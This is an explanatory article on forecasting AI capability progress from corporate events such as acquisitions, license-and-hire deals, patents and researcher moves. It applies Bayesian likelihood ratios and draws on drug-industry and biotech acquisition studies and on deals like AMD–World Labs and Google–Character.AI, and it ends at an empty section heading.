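# Forecasting AI capability progress from corporate acquisitions and talent movements

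## What is being forecast and how a corporate event can count as evidence

Forecasting AI capability progress from corporate events is a branch of technology forecasting. Its practitioners estimate how quickly AI systems will improve, and who will improve them, from public information about which startups AI companies buy, which patents they file, which target dates they announce, and which researchers they gain or lose. Capability progress means improvement in what AI systems can do, as measured by tests, by the length of the tasks they finish, or by the work they take over from people. The companies that matter most are the frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which train models at or near the best available at the time.

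Attempts to forecast AI are about as old as AI, and most went badly. Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, suspect that vague targets were partly to blame. Their main exception is a 1995 textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who plotted the ratings of the best chess programs from 1965 onward, extended the line, and correctly predicted that a program would pass Garry Kasparov's level in 1997. Chess has a widely accepted rating scale, but "machine intelligence" does not. Forecasters who work from corporate events have a further problem, because they can confirm that a purchase or resignation happened but must use judgement to decide what it implies about technology.

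### Three questions that people run together

Commentary on a deal tends to mix three questions. The first is how fast the best AI systems will improve, whoever builds them. The second is which lab will have the strongest system at a given date. The third is whether a particular technical approach, such as a new way to give models long-term memory, will work well enough for the big labs to adopt it.

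Suppose a frontier lab hires twenty memory researchers from a rival. The hire matters for forecasting which lab will lead, because one lost the people the other gained. It matters little for forecasting the pace of the field, since the researchers will do much the same work as before unless their new employer gives them far more computing power. The hire shows that the lab values the team, but not that memory research is about to pay off, because the lab may assign all twenty to something else.

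Spending on data centres, by contrast, is mainly evidence about the pace of AI progress. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study, counts capital investment among the inputs with predictive value because it reflects informed bets by people with their own money at stake. If every lab builds at the same rate, this spending does not help identify the leader. It is also not evidence for any particular method, because the same chips can run many of them.

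A corporate event can be evidence for one forecast and irrelevant to another, as a recent case shows. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of text. The delay matters for forecasts of which company will lead, since rivals gain at least six weeks. It matters a little for forecasts of the field's overall pace, if Anthropic was going to set the next record. It isn't evidence that a training technique failed, because Anthropic's stated reasons were the security of the model's weights and the quality of its alignment, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary on the announcement.

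### The direct measures

Measurements of AI are the first place to look to learn how fast it is improving. The most familiar are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems with a scoring rule. Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, meaning that the top models all score near the maximum and the test no longer separates them. An index avoids this problem by combining many benchmarks into one scale. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index, maintained by the research organisation Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on the index grew almost twice as fast over the latest two years as over the two years before, with a 90% acceleration in April 2024.

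A different approach measures how long a task a model can finish. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, gives each model software tasks and times how long skilled people need for them. The model's "time horizon" is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. For Claude Opus 4.5, in December 2025, it was nearly five hours. Growth in time horizons also sped up in 2024, but by 40%, and Epoch AI dates the change to October. The two measures' estimates of the speedup therefore differ by a factor of two.

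The newest measure is the share of AI research that AI performs. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that labs publish this figure, and gives Anthropic's own. It uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, no AI involvement, to AL5, no human involvement. At AL4, the AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude worked at AL4 on 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, and at AL5 on none of it. Anthropic calculated these figures from its own records, including Slack messages, so outsiders cannot recompute them. The measure also tracks progress only indirectly, through something that speeds it up.

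Even direct measures can track one kind of progress and miss another. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training, and lower is better. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's loss figures for the first time and warned that they leave out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns from rewards for good answers. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an account of Kaplan's article by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later model o3 had almost the same loss, 0.904 and 0.902, but scored 127 and 149 on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. GPT-4.5 had a clearly better loss, 0.876, but scored only 137. A forecaster who watched loss alone would have ranked GPT-4.5 above o3 and missed that large-scale reinforcement learning had worked.

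With measures like these, a forecaster can turn each of the three questions into a claim that anyone could check on a set date, which Gruetzemacher and colleagues treat as a condition for a forecast to be worth much. A claim about pace could be that the top score on the Epoch index will pass a stated number by the end of 2027. A claim about the lead could be that a model from a named lab will hold the top score on that date. A claim about a method could be that by then at least two frontier labs will have written, in the documentation of a released model, that they use it. The claim about the lead covers only released models, because outsiders can't score the others.

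### Why outsiders still want indirect evidence

Labs have better models than the ones they sell. On Anthropic's version of the index, its best released model, Fable 5.2, scores 179.4. 机器之心 reports that an internal model from September 2026 scores 181.8 and another from November scores 186.3. The November model leads Fable 5.2 by 6.9 points, which is more than Fable 5.1 gained over Fable 5. OpenAI also has an unreleased model from November. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on conversations with more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates, and its sources describe the unreleased models at both companies as far more powerful than the public ones.

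This weakens forecasts of the lead most directly. Amodei has said that Anthropic held its Mythos model back from February to June 2026 and probably gave up much of a several-month lead. Anyone who ranked labs by released models that spring had Anthropic too low. The labs can't settle the ranking either. Anthropic has no index score for OpenAI's November model, and it scored OpenAI's released models in their public settings but Claude in its best internal ones.

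Estimates of pace also suffer when they leave out unreleased models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on eleven weeks inside the company, with access to internal data and about fifteen staff interviews. METR found that Anthropic's index scores had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* explains that this estimate includes three unreleased models that Anthropic finished training between July and October. The blogger thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone with only the public models could reasonably have seen a single jump at Mythos and no change in the underlying rate.

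The gap may widen, and Patel (2026) argues in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* that it will by default. If progress speeds up, the same delay in months hides a larger difference in ability. Releasing a model also takes work that does nothing for a lab's own research, such as misuse filters, user interfaces and legal review, and a lab that expects AI to build better AI has less and less reason to do that work. Patel is arguing for a law that would force release, so the case is one-sided, and both companies still have a reason to release models because they want revenue and customers. Neither objection affects the point about speed and delay.

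An AI company's methods are harder to observe than its models' scores. METR wrote about a hundred pages on Anthropic, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, describing the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who defended the cuts on the grounds that the details of what drives the speed-up are commercially sensitive and would show others how to go faster. The public therefore has a decent estimate of Anthropic's pace but knows very little about the techniques behind it. Acquisitions, patents and hires attract attention partly because they are among the few public signs of those techniques.

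These traces are still not good evidence. Even with its access, METR thought the true acceleration at Anthropic might be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the old rate, and a forecaster with only a list of acquisitions should expect to do worse. For research automation, Sarma and colleagues judge inference from indirect signals "far less reliable" than monitoring by the labs themselves. Indirect signals can also suggest the wrong cause. Many outsiders use computing power as a proxy for progress, but METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's acceleration, and McCandlish says that people usually overestimate how much compute Claude models take to train.

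### The kinds of corporate evidence

An *acquisition* is the purchase of a whole company, including its staff, products and intellectual property. An *acqui-hire* is an acquisition made mainly to obtain the company's staff. In a *license-and-hire deal*, or reverse acqui-hire, the buyer hires a startup's key staff and licenses its technology without buying the company. A *patent* is a time-limited exclusive right to an invention that a government grants in return for a public description of it. A *roadmap* is a published plan that ties technical goals to dates. *Talent flow* is the movement of researchers and engineers between employers.

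These differ in how much a company must spend or risk to give a false impression. Publishing an ambitious date takes little of either. Buying a company is expensive, though a buyer can have many reasons for it. In October, Anthropic told investors in the prospectus for its stock market listing that it had put off pretraining a new model for more than a month, and Amodei's essay disclosed the delay to the public in November. No outsider saw the original schedule, but Tech Trenches, which doubts nearly everything about the essay, accepts that Anthropic moved something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

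### Base rates and likelihood ratios

That last inference has a general form, and it comes from Bayes' rule. A forecaster starts with a base rate, which is how often an outcome occurs in comparable cases, before any evidence about this case. Then comes the evidence, and the question is how much more probable that evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. The answer is the likelihood ratio:

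likelihood ratio = P(evidence if the hypothesis is true) ÷ P(evidence if the hypothesis is false)

The rule is simplest in odds. To get the odds of an outcome, divide its probability by the probability that it does not happen, so 20% becomes 0.2 ÷ 0.8 = 0.25. Then:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

In an invented example from another industry, a hundred startups are each working on a new battery, and experience suggests that 20 of the batteries will pass a durability test. Carmakers sign supply contracts with 60% of the startups whose batteries will pass and 30% of those whose batteries will fail, so the likelihood ratio of a contract is 2. For a startup that has signed one, the odds of passing go from 0.25 to 0.5, which is a probability of 0.5 ÷ 1.5, or 33%. Counting the startups gives the same answer, because contracts go to 12 of the 20 whose batteries will pass and 24 of the 80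 whose batteries will fail, and 12 out of 36 is a third.

If the battery starts with a 20% chance of passing, a contract that doubles the odds still leaves it more likely to fail than to pass. Raising the probability to 80% would take evidence with a likelihood ratio of 16. With a base rate of 2%, a ratio of 2 raises the probability only to about 4%.

If carmakers instead sign with 30% of the good startups and 30% of the bad ones, the ratio is 1, the odds stay at 0.25, and the contract is no evidence. A large contract or heavy press coverage makes no difference unless it is more common among the startups whose batteries work. This is easy to overlook with corporate events. People ask whether a lab would buy a startup whose technology worked, and stop when they see that it would. They don't ask how often labs buy startups whose technology does not work, which may be nearly as often if the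 buyers mainly want the staff.

The ratio also depends on which of the three questions the forecaster is asking. For the twenty memory researchers who changed employers, it might be well above 1 for the claim that their new lab will take the lead and almost exactly 1 for any claim about the pace of the field. Using one ratio for both claims would be a mistake, even if that ratio were calculated correctly.

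The absence of an event can also be evidence. In the battery example, 8 of the 20 good startups and 56 of the 80 bad ones have no contract, so a startup without one has a 12.5% chance of passing, down from 20%. Similarly, a startup is less likely to be good if no lab has tried to buy it, provided the labs knew about it and it was for sale.

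## What the sale of a whole company says about its technology

If the lack of a buyer counts slightly against a startup, a purchase should count in its favour. The usual reasoning is that the buyer inspects the technology, pays for it because it works, keeps developing it, and eventually sells a product that uses it. Commentators also treat a cheap sale or a closure as a sign that the technical approach failed.

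Each link is plausible on its own, but four independent links that each hold 80% of the time will all hold only about 41% of the time (0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41). A forecaster would also need the same figure for startups that nobody bought.

### Where each link can break

Before a purchase, the buyer's engineers can usually run the startup's software, read its code and question its staff, which lets them check that a demonstration is genuine. The important question for a young AI method is whether it will keep improving with more data and computing power, and this is much harder to answer because nobody has run that experiment yet. Rival bidders make it harder still by leaving less time to investigate.

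The purchase of a company is weaker evidence that its technology works than it seems, because buyers also pay for staff (covered in the next section), customers, data and patents, and sometimes to keep the company away from a competitor. The form of payment also matters, because a buyer whose shares have risen sharply can pay billions in stock while giving up only a small part of itself.

Whether a buyer continues development depends partly on things unrelated to the technology, such as whether the executive who wanted the deal stays in the job. The buyer may also abandon a product that takes too long, or use the technology only in its own operations, where outsiders never see it.

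Inferring from a closure that the technology failed is even less reliable. An owner may close a company because its approach doesn't work. Other possible reasons are that the approach works but needs ten more years of spending, that there was an accident, or that a competitor is ahead with the same approach. In that last case, the closure is, if anything, evidence for the approach.

### How the inference did in past cases

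In January 2014, Google bought DeepMind, a small London company with no product, for a price that press reports put between $400 million and $650 million. The main public evidence of DeepMind's technology was a paper from the month before, in which a single program used reinforcement learning with a neural network to learn seven Atari games from only the screen image and the score. The program beat earlier methods on six of the games and an expert human player on three. The news site Re/code, which broke the story, described the deal as largely a purchase of talent.

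Google kept developing what it had bought. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and its protein-structure program AlphaFold won two of its researchers a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI lab, and the combined group builds the Gemini models. So all four links held in the end, though Gemini is based mostly on the transformer, a network design that Google's own researchers published in 2017. Reinforcement learning returned as a later stage of training. An observer in 2014 would have been right to conclude that Google had found an exceptional team, but only partly right to conclude that game-playing programs would lead straight to general AI, and even that part took about ten years to prove true.

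In the second half of 2013 Google bought eight robotics companies, the last of them Boston Dynamics, whose walking robots were already famous from online videos. Press coverage presented the purchases as a sign that robots would soon be used outside the laboratory, although Andy Rubin, the executive in charge, asked for a ten-year horizon. Rubin left Google in October 2014. In March 2016 Bloomberg reported that Google's parent, Alphabet, wanted to sell Boston Dynamics because executives did not expect it to produce a marketable product within a few years. SoftBank agreed to buy it in 2017, and Hyundai took control in 2021.

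Observers who took the resale as evidence against walking robots were also wrong, since Boston Dynamics put Spot, its four-legged robot, on general sale in 2020. Another company in the same batch of acquisitions, the Japanese startup Schaft, scored highest at the US military's robotics trials in December 2013, and Alphabet closed it in 2018. These cases show no clear relation between the quality of a machine and what its owner did with it, and the departure of the deals' sponsor better explains the owner's decisions.

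A sceptical reading of the sale held up in the case of Vicarious, a Californian lab that had spent about a decade trying to build superintelligence. Alphabet bought it in 2022 and split it up. According to IoT World Today's *Alphabet-Owned Intrinsic Acquires Robotic Software Company*, the chief executive and a team of engineers and business staff went to Intrinsic, Alphabet's robot-software company, while a smaller team went to DeepMind with the chief technology officer, Dileep George. In issue 293 of the AI research newsletter *Import AI*, Clark called the arrangement "slightly strange" and noted that Vicarious had favoured methods closer to the human brain than the cruder networks most AI companies used.

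A buyer that believed those methods were the way to superintelligence would probably have kept the team together and given it more computing power. Alphabet split the team and assigned most of it to industrial robots. Vicarious was already describing its business as robots for palletizing, picking and packing, so its ambition had shrunk before the sale. The split was only modest evidence against Vicarious's methods at the time, but the cruder networks went on to produce every leading model of 2026.

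Self-driving cars are the hardest test of inferring the state of a technology from the sale of a company, because three well-funded efforts ended within about four years. In December 2020, Uber handed its self-driving unit to the startup Aurora and invested $400 million in Aurora as part of the deal. Ford and Volkswagen shut their joint venture, Argo AI, in October 2022, and Ford wrote off $2.7 billion. General Motors stopped funding its subsidiary Cruise's robotaxi service in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion. In October 2023, a Cruise car had dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street, and California had suspended Cruise's driverless permit.

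Many observers concluded that the technology did not work. Weeks before Argo closed, Bloomberg Businessweek published an article titled *Even After $100 Billion, Self-Driving Cars Are Going Nowhere*. But Alphabet never sold Waymo, and Fortune reported in November 2026 that Waymo's cars were giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets, although the company had just paused its driverless freeway rides after several cars entered a construction closure. Aurora began hauling freight in driverless trucks in Texas in 2025.

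One mistake was to treat the three exits as separate pieces of evidence. Suppose a forecaster had started at even odds that driverless taxis would work within a few years, and had given each exit a likelihood ratio of one half. Three such updates would cut the odds to one to eight, a probability of 11%. But the exits had a common cause, the long wait and enormous cost that all three owners faced, so together they deserved little more weight than one of them.

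The other mistake was to blame the approach. Uber, Argo, Cruise and Waymo all combined laser sensors, cameras, radar and detailed maps. They differed in their owners' patience and the state of their programmes. General Motors even cited growing competition among robotaxis as a reason for stopping, which it would not have faced if the approach didn't work.

### How often buyers shut a project down

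Famous cases can't show how often buyers shut down the projects they acquire, but economists have measured this in the drug industry. Each drug project has a name, a target disease and public milestones, so researchers can follow it from one owner to the next. Cunningham, Ederer and Ma (2021), in *Killer Acquisitions*, tracked more than 16,000 drug projects from more than 4,000 companies over about twenty-five years to find out whether established firms buy potential rivals' projects in order to end them. In one of their examples, Questcor, which had a monopoly on a hormone drug for infantile spasms, bought the US rights to a synthetic competitor in 2013 and never developed it.

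Cunningham and colleagues compare acquired drug projects that overlap with the buyer's own work with those that do not. A project overlaps if the buyer already has a drug or project for the same kind of condition that works by the same mechanism. Before the purchases, overlapping and non-overlapping projects were equally likely to continue development. Afterwards, the overlapping ones were 23.4% less likely to continue. The difference came mainly from markets with few competing drugs and from buyers whose own patent had a long time to run, where a new rival would have reduced the buyer's profits most. Overlapping deals also clustered just below the size at which US firms must notify the antitrust authorities. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that between 5.3% and 7.4% of the acquisitions in their sample, or 46 to 63 a year, were killer acquisitions, meaning purchases made to stop the development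 of a future competitor.

The study also tested more innocent explanations. The buyers' later drugs did not resemble the ones they dropped, which suggests they were not after the chemistry. They do not seem to have wanted the scientists either, since only 22% of the inventors ever worked for the buyer, and those who did became no more productive. Nor were the projects already failing, since development had not slowed before the sale.

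Buyers rarely acquire a company to kill a competing project, so a forecaster should be cautious about explaining a dropped project this way. Suppose, for illustration, that 6 purchases in 100 are made for this purpose and that a third of the other 94 projects stop for ordinary reasons, such as disappointing results. Then about 31 projects stop for ordinary reasons and 6 are killed to prevent competition, so a forecaster who knows only that a buyer dropped a project should put the chance that it was killed at about one in six. The chance is higher if the buyer had a competing product and should be close to zero if it had none.

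Buyers probably suppress technology less often in AI than in the drug industry, at least when the technology is a technical method. The owner of a drug's patent can stop anyone from developing the molecule, whereas the buyer of an AI startup can withdraw its product but often can't suppress the method, because it has already been published and the researchers who understand it can leave.

### What happens to the inventors

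Even a buyer with good intentions can slow down the people it acquires. *The Impact of Acquisitions in the Biotechnology Sector on R&D Productivity* (Verginer, Parisi and colleagues, 2022) followed 15,318 inventors through 1,375 acquisitions of biotechnology companies between 1990 and 2010. It compared inventors whose employer had just been acquired with inventors whose employer would be acquired later, because companies that attract buyers differ from those that don't.

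In the five years after a sale, the probability that an inventor had left rose by 13.5 percentage points relative to the comparison group. Patents weighted by later citations, a rough measure of how much an inventor's work matters to others, fell by about 30%, with a plausible range from 19% to 39%. Verginer and colleagues report the fall as 35%, but they estimated it on a logarithmic scale, where 35% converts to about 30%. The decline became clear within two years and had not reversed after five. It was larger among inventors who stayed with the buyer than among those who left.

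Patents are an imperfect record, since an inventor who stays but moves to work that the buyer keeps secret would count here as having left. Still, the comparison group makes it hard to attribute the fall to the kind of company that gets bought. The size of the effect matters for forecasting. The average result in this sample was the opposite of the faster progress that people often expect from a team with a rich new owner.

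Inventors whose patents fell into at least four of the buyer's own technology classes were the exception, and their output rose. Together with the drug study, this suggests that overlap is a good sign for the acquired inventors' future research but a bad sign for their product's survival. A buyer that already works on the same problem can judge and use the inventors it acquires, but it also has more reason to drop their product.

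### Predicting the purchase itself

An acquisition gives less information if the two companies' fit already made it likely. One way to estimate fit is to compare their patents. *Machine learning-based similarity measure to forecast M&A from patent data* (Albora, Straccamore and Zaccaria, 2024) covers 8,737 companies, the 547 mergers and acquisitions among them, and their patents from 2000 to 2012 in 7,132 categories.

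MASS scores the similarity of two companies by how much one's patent categories help in guessing the other's. In the paper's example, there are 100 categories. Company A has patents in 20 of them, company T has patents in 5, and they share 3. The chance that A works in a randomly chosen category is 20%. It rises to 60% if T works in that category and falls to about 18% if T does not. The score uses a standard measure of uncertainty, 2 × p × (1 − p), where p is the chance that A works in the category. Uncertainty is 0.32 before T's categories are known and averages about 0.303 afterwards, a small drop because T works in only 5 of the 100 categories. That is a fall of about 5%, so the similarity is 0.05. The score is negative if T's presence in a category makes A's less likely.

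The score adapted for corporate deals uses amounts of patenting instead of a yes or no, gives more weight to rare categories, and multiplies the result by the size of A's patent portfolio relative to T's, since large companies usually buy small ones.

For each real deal, Albora and colleagues generated 200 random pairs of companies and tested whether MASS, a score calculated from past patents, could pick out the real pair. MASS beat the previous best method, a simpler similarity measure, on every test, and beat a neural network on the full set of deals. The paper plots the accuracy scores without giving the numbers, so the ranking of the methods is the usable result. Finding the buyer of a given target was easier than finding the target of a given buyer. In 123 of the 547 deals, the two companies shared no patent category, and the neural network did better than MASS on those deals.

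The 200-to-1 test makes any method look more accurate than it would be in practice, because deals are much rarer among all possible pairs of companies than they are in the test. The battery example showed the same base-rate problem. Suppose a score identifies half of all deals and wrongly flags one random pair in a thousand. In the test it would flag about 274 real deals and 109 false ones, so 71% of the pairs it flagged would be real deals. But 8,737 companies form about 76 million possible pairs of buyer and target, and only about 50 of those pairs made a deal in a typical year. Applied to all of them, the same score would identify 25 deals and wrongly flag about 76,000 pairs.

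Patent similarity is therefore useful for narrowing a list of candidates, but much less useful for predicting that one company will buy another. It also doesn't show whether the target's technology works. After a sale, if the patents had already made the two companies an obvious match, good fit explains most of the purchase. If they had not, the buyer had some other reason, which the forecaster should look for.

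### AMD and World Labs

On September 28, 2026, the chipmaker AMD agreed to buy World Labs, a two-year-old AI company led by Fei-Fei Li, for about $8.2 billion in stock. The purchase closed on November 13 (Infobae, *AMD cerró la compra de World Labs, la startup de Fei-Fei Li*, 2026). World Labs builds world models. These learn how objects look and move in three dimensions from data such as video, while language models learn mainly from text (Oreskovic, *AMD acquires startup cofounded by ‘godmother of AI’ Fei-Fei Li*, 2026). Many in the industry expect robots to need world models.

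AMD had a better look at World Labs' technology than most buyers get. Its venture arm had invested in two of the startup's funding rounds, according to AMD's *Investing in World Labs*, and engineers from both companies had spent about a year adapting World Labs' models to AMD's chips. That strengthens the first link, but AMD was also judging a company it partly owned and had publicly promoted. Li appeared in the January keynote of AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, and said that part of World Labs' model ran on AMD hardware, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD acquires AI legend Fei-Fei Li's World Labs for $8.2 billion*.

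In its announcement, AMD said the team would give it "deeper insight into how workloads are evolving" and help shape its future products. Financial Express' *‘Godmother of AI’ is now AMD’s chief scientist* quotes the analyst Patrick Moorhead, who called the deal "a talent and model-insight buy, not a revenue play." Atif Malik of Citigroup listed three motives: more leading AI engineers, a better position in AI for the physical world, and better complete systems. A chipmaker could want all of these even if another lab's world models turned out to be better.

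A forecaster may infer the following:

- AMD expects world models to become an important job for its chips. This is the best-supported conclusion, because it matches the stated reason and AMD paid billions in line with it.
- World Labs' models train and run acceptably on AMD's hardware. AMD's engineers had a year to find out otherwise.
- World models are slightly more likely to prove useful for robots than they seemed in August. A likelihood ratio of 1.3 seems generous, given how many other reasons AMD had, and it would move a 20% estimate to about 25%.
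- Almost nothing follows about which frontier lab will lead or how fast the field will move. AMD does not compete for the top model, and the researchers were already doing this work.

The purchase also supports predictions that anyone can check. Li's co-founders, Justin Johnson and Ben Mildenhall, have said they will keep leading the team with Li, so a forecaster can ask whether all three will still be at AMD in November 2027. *AMD to acquire another AI software firm, World Labs* (McCallion, 2026) reports that World Labs released its newest model, Atlas, on September 1. The company has promised that Atlas will power future versions of Marble, its 3D-scene product. Another question is whether such a version will be on sale by the end of 2027. The biotechnology results are a reason to set both probabilities lower than the announcements suggest, though it is unclear how far results from drug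 patents apply to an AI lab.

### Three checks for any sale

The price means little until a forecaster compares it with the money investors put in and the company's last valuation. A company that sells for less than it raised has lost money for its backers as a group, and the people who knew it best accepted that loss. World Labs had raised $1.23 billion by February 2026, according to The Indian Express' *Why AMD is buying World Labs*, so AMD's price of $8.2 billion was nearly seven times the total. The price was also more than 60% above the valuation of about $5 billion discussed in January funding talks, according to a Bloomberg report cited in ABC Money's *AMD Closes $8.2bn World Labs Deal, Hires Fei-Fei Li* (2026). Uber's self-driving unit, by contrast, was valued at $7.25 billion in 2019 and sold for about $4 billion in 2020.

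Both comparisons need a correction for market-wide changes in valuations. If investors were valuing every AI lab more highly in 2026, much of World Labs' rise came from that general increase. Stock deals, such as AMD's purchase, which it paid for entirely with new shares equal to about 0.9% of those outstanding, need a second correction. The check measures what the parties thought of the company. It would have correctly flagged Uber's unit as a weak business, but applying that result to driverless cars in general would have been misleading.

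Whether the product continues is a better guide to the technology, but it takes a year or more to observe. New versions and new customers are stronger evidence than a web page that stays up. If the product disappears, the forecaster should check whether the buyer sold a competing one. If the buyer divides the company, as Alphabet divided Vicarious, the forecaster should track what the larger group works on.

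The reasons companies give need the most discounting. Nearly every announcement of a purchase praises the technology, so the praise has a likelihood ratio close to 1. Reasons deserve more weight if the company lost something by giving them, as Ford did with its write-off, or if they went against its interest, as General Motors' remark about competitors did. Omissions can be informative too. In its announcement, AMD commits the World Labs team to model research but does not mention Marble. World Labs promised future versions of Marble in its own post, and that promise is more likely to lapse than AMD's commitment.

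## What a license-and-hire deal says about a startup's technology

AMD acquired all of World Labs. Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Nvidia have often chosen license-and-hire deals instead, in which the startup continues to exist. Headlines often call these deals acquisitions, and they can cost as much. But they are weaker evidence that the startup's technology works, because a company may want the people and have little use for what they built.

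### How the deal works

*The Rise of the Pracquisition* (Hutchinson, 2026), a law review article whose title shortens "practically an acquisition", explains how license-and-hire deals work. An early example was Microsoft's March 2024 deal with Inflection AI, which trained its own language models and ran a chatbot, Pi. Microsoft hired almost all of Inflection's employees, including co-founder Mustafa Suleyman, and paid about $650 million, of which $620 million was for a license to the startup's technology and $30 million was for a waiver of legal claims over the hiring. Inflection's investors received money and gave up their right to sue, and the company remained independent.

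In an ordinary acquisition, all shareholders, including employees the buyer does not want, receive a share of the price in proportion to their holdings. In a license-and-hire deal, the buyer pays the people it hires through new salaries and stock, and pays a license fee to the startup, which can pass it on to its investors and remaining staff. Hutchinson concludes that the people left behind generally get far less than they would have from a full purchase.

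Hutchinson explains why a buyer that wants only a startup's people would still pay to license its technology. If the founders just left, investors could accuse them and the board of failing in their duty to shareholders. A license fee gives the investors some money and lets the board describe the deal as an ordinary sale of rights. Part of the fee is therefore a settlement, and its size depends on what will satisfy the investors. Google made a $2.7 billion license-and-hire deal with the chatbot company Character.AI in August 2024. People who worked on AI at Google told The Wall Street Journal that they did not know what Google would do with the technology it had licensed.

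These deals differ in how much of the startup they leave behind. Amazon's deal with Adept, which was building AI agents for business tasks, left about 20 employees, with the former head of engineering as chief executive, according to The Hindu's *Amazon hires execs from Adept AI to push AI efforts*. Google hired the chief executive of Windsurf, a maker of AI coding tools, in July 2025, and within days another startup, Cognition, agreed to buy the rest of the company. Accounts differ on whom Nvidia took from the chip designer Groq in December 2025. *Nvidia pays $6bn for Poolside's model factory* (Dina, 2026) reports that it took the top engineers, while Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia Reportedly Strikes $7B Licensing And Investment Deal With AI Startup Poolside* says the founders and most of the staff.

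Buyers like license-and-hire deals because they are fast. Under US law, companies must report large acquisitions to the antitrust authorities and wait before completing them. These deals usually avoid this because the buyer does not take control of the startup. Hutchinson cites research showing that significant merger investigations now last nearly a year on average. An acquisition can also fail. Penguin Random House agreed to buy a rival publisher in 2020, but a court blocked the purchase almost two years later, and Penguin had to pay a $200 million breakup fee.

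OpenAI had a $3 billion deal to buy Windsurf, but Google moved faster. Garfinkle (2025), in *OpenAI's $3 billion deal with AI coding startup Windsurf collapses*, reported that OpenAI's exclusive right to negotiate had expired and that Google had stepped in with a licensing deal.

### Prices and staff in eight deals

Most of the figures below come from unnamed people who spoke to reporters. Bloomberg's *Google Hires Staff From AI Startup Contextual In Licensing Deal* (2026) is the source for Contextual AI, which built tools that let language models answer questions from a company's own documents. Decart makes software that helps AI models run faster on different kinds of chip. NDTV Profit's *Amazon to Pay About $7.5 Billion For Decart AI Assets* gives its price, and Wrobel's *Amazon to buy Israeli startup Decart for a reported $7.5 billion* gives the size of its workforce. The headcounts for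 Inflection, Character.AI and Windsurf, and Windsurf's price, come from press reports at the time. The price per person is the reported price divided by the number of people who moved.

| Deal | Date | Reported price | Staff who moved | Price per person | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft–Inflection | March 2024 | $650 million | Almost all of about 70 | About $9 million | Hutchinson; press reports |
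| Amazon–Adept | June 2024 | Undisclosed; investors recovered the $414 million they had put in | Co-founders and part of the team | Unknown | Hutchinson; The Hindu |
| Google–Character.AI | August 2024 | $2.7 billion | About 30, including co-founder Noam Shazeer | About $90 million | Hutchinson; press reports |
| Google–Windsurf | July 2025 | $2.4 billion | About 40, including the chief executive | About $60 million | Press reports |
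| Nvidia–Groq | December 2025 | $20 billion | Accounts conflict | Unknown | Dina; Asianet Newsable |
| Google–Contextual AI | May 2026 | About $100 million | More than 20 researchers | $4 million to $5 million | Bloomberg |
| Nvidia–Poolside | August 2026 | $6 billion, plus $1 billion for a stake | Offers to 109 | $55 million if all accept | Dina |
| Amazon–Decart | November 2026, not yet complete | About $7.5 billion | Up to about 120 | At least $62 million | NDTV Profit; Wrobel |

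Hutchinson quotes an estimate that Inflection's early investors would get 1.5 times their $225 million and its later investors 1.1 times their $1.3 billion. That adds up to about $1.77 billion, nearly three times what Microsoft paid. If the estimate is right, most of the money came from another source, such as Inflection's unspent cash.

Some headlines put Nvidia's deal with Poolside, a startup that builds AI coding models, at $7 billion, which adds Nvidia's investment to the $6 billion license fee. Accounts also disagree about what Nvidia licensed. Asianet Newsable reports that it was Poolside's models, while Dina reports that it was the software Poolside used to build them. Dina's account is more plausible because Poolside had released models that anyone could download, and Nvidia would have had little reason to pay $6 billion for those.

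Amazon's deal with Decart is only partly a license-and-hire deal. Amazon is buying Decart's chip optimization technology instead of licensing it, and the deal needs regulatory clearance, according to CNA's *Amazon to buy Decart's AI chip optimization tech*. The purchase excludes Decart's AI models, which edit live video and simulate physical worlds.

In a ninth deal, the price per person depends heavily on who counts as hired. Mechanize builds simulated workplaces and grading systems that AI companies can use to train and test coding agents. SiliconANGLE's *Google targets AI startup Mechanize's technology and talent in proposed $1.5B deal* (2026) reported in August that Google was discussing hiring some of Mechanize's staff and taking a non-exclusive license, which would leave the startup free to license the same technology to others.

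Google has completed its deal with Mechanize, according to Sina's *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026), which reports that co-founder Tamay Besiroglu joined Google DeepMind in August and that more than ten engineers also moved. Sina describes the financial terms as public but gives only the $1.5 billion figure from the earlier talks, so the final price is unconfirmed. *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup* (Dina, 2026) put the whole staff at about 35. At $1.5 billion, the price would be about $43 million per person if all 35 moved, or $100 million per person if 15 did.

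### Why price does not measure technical merit

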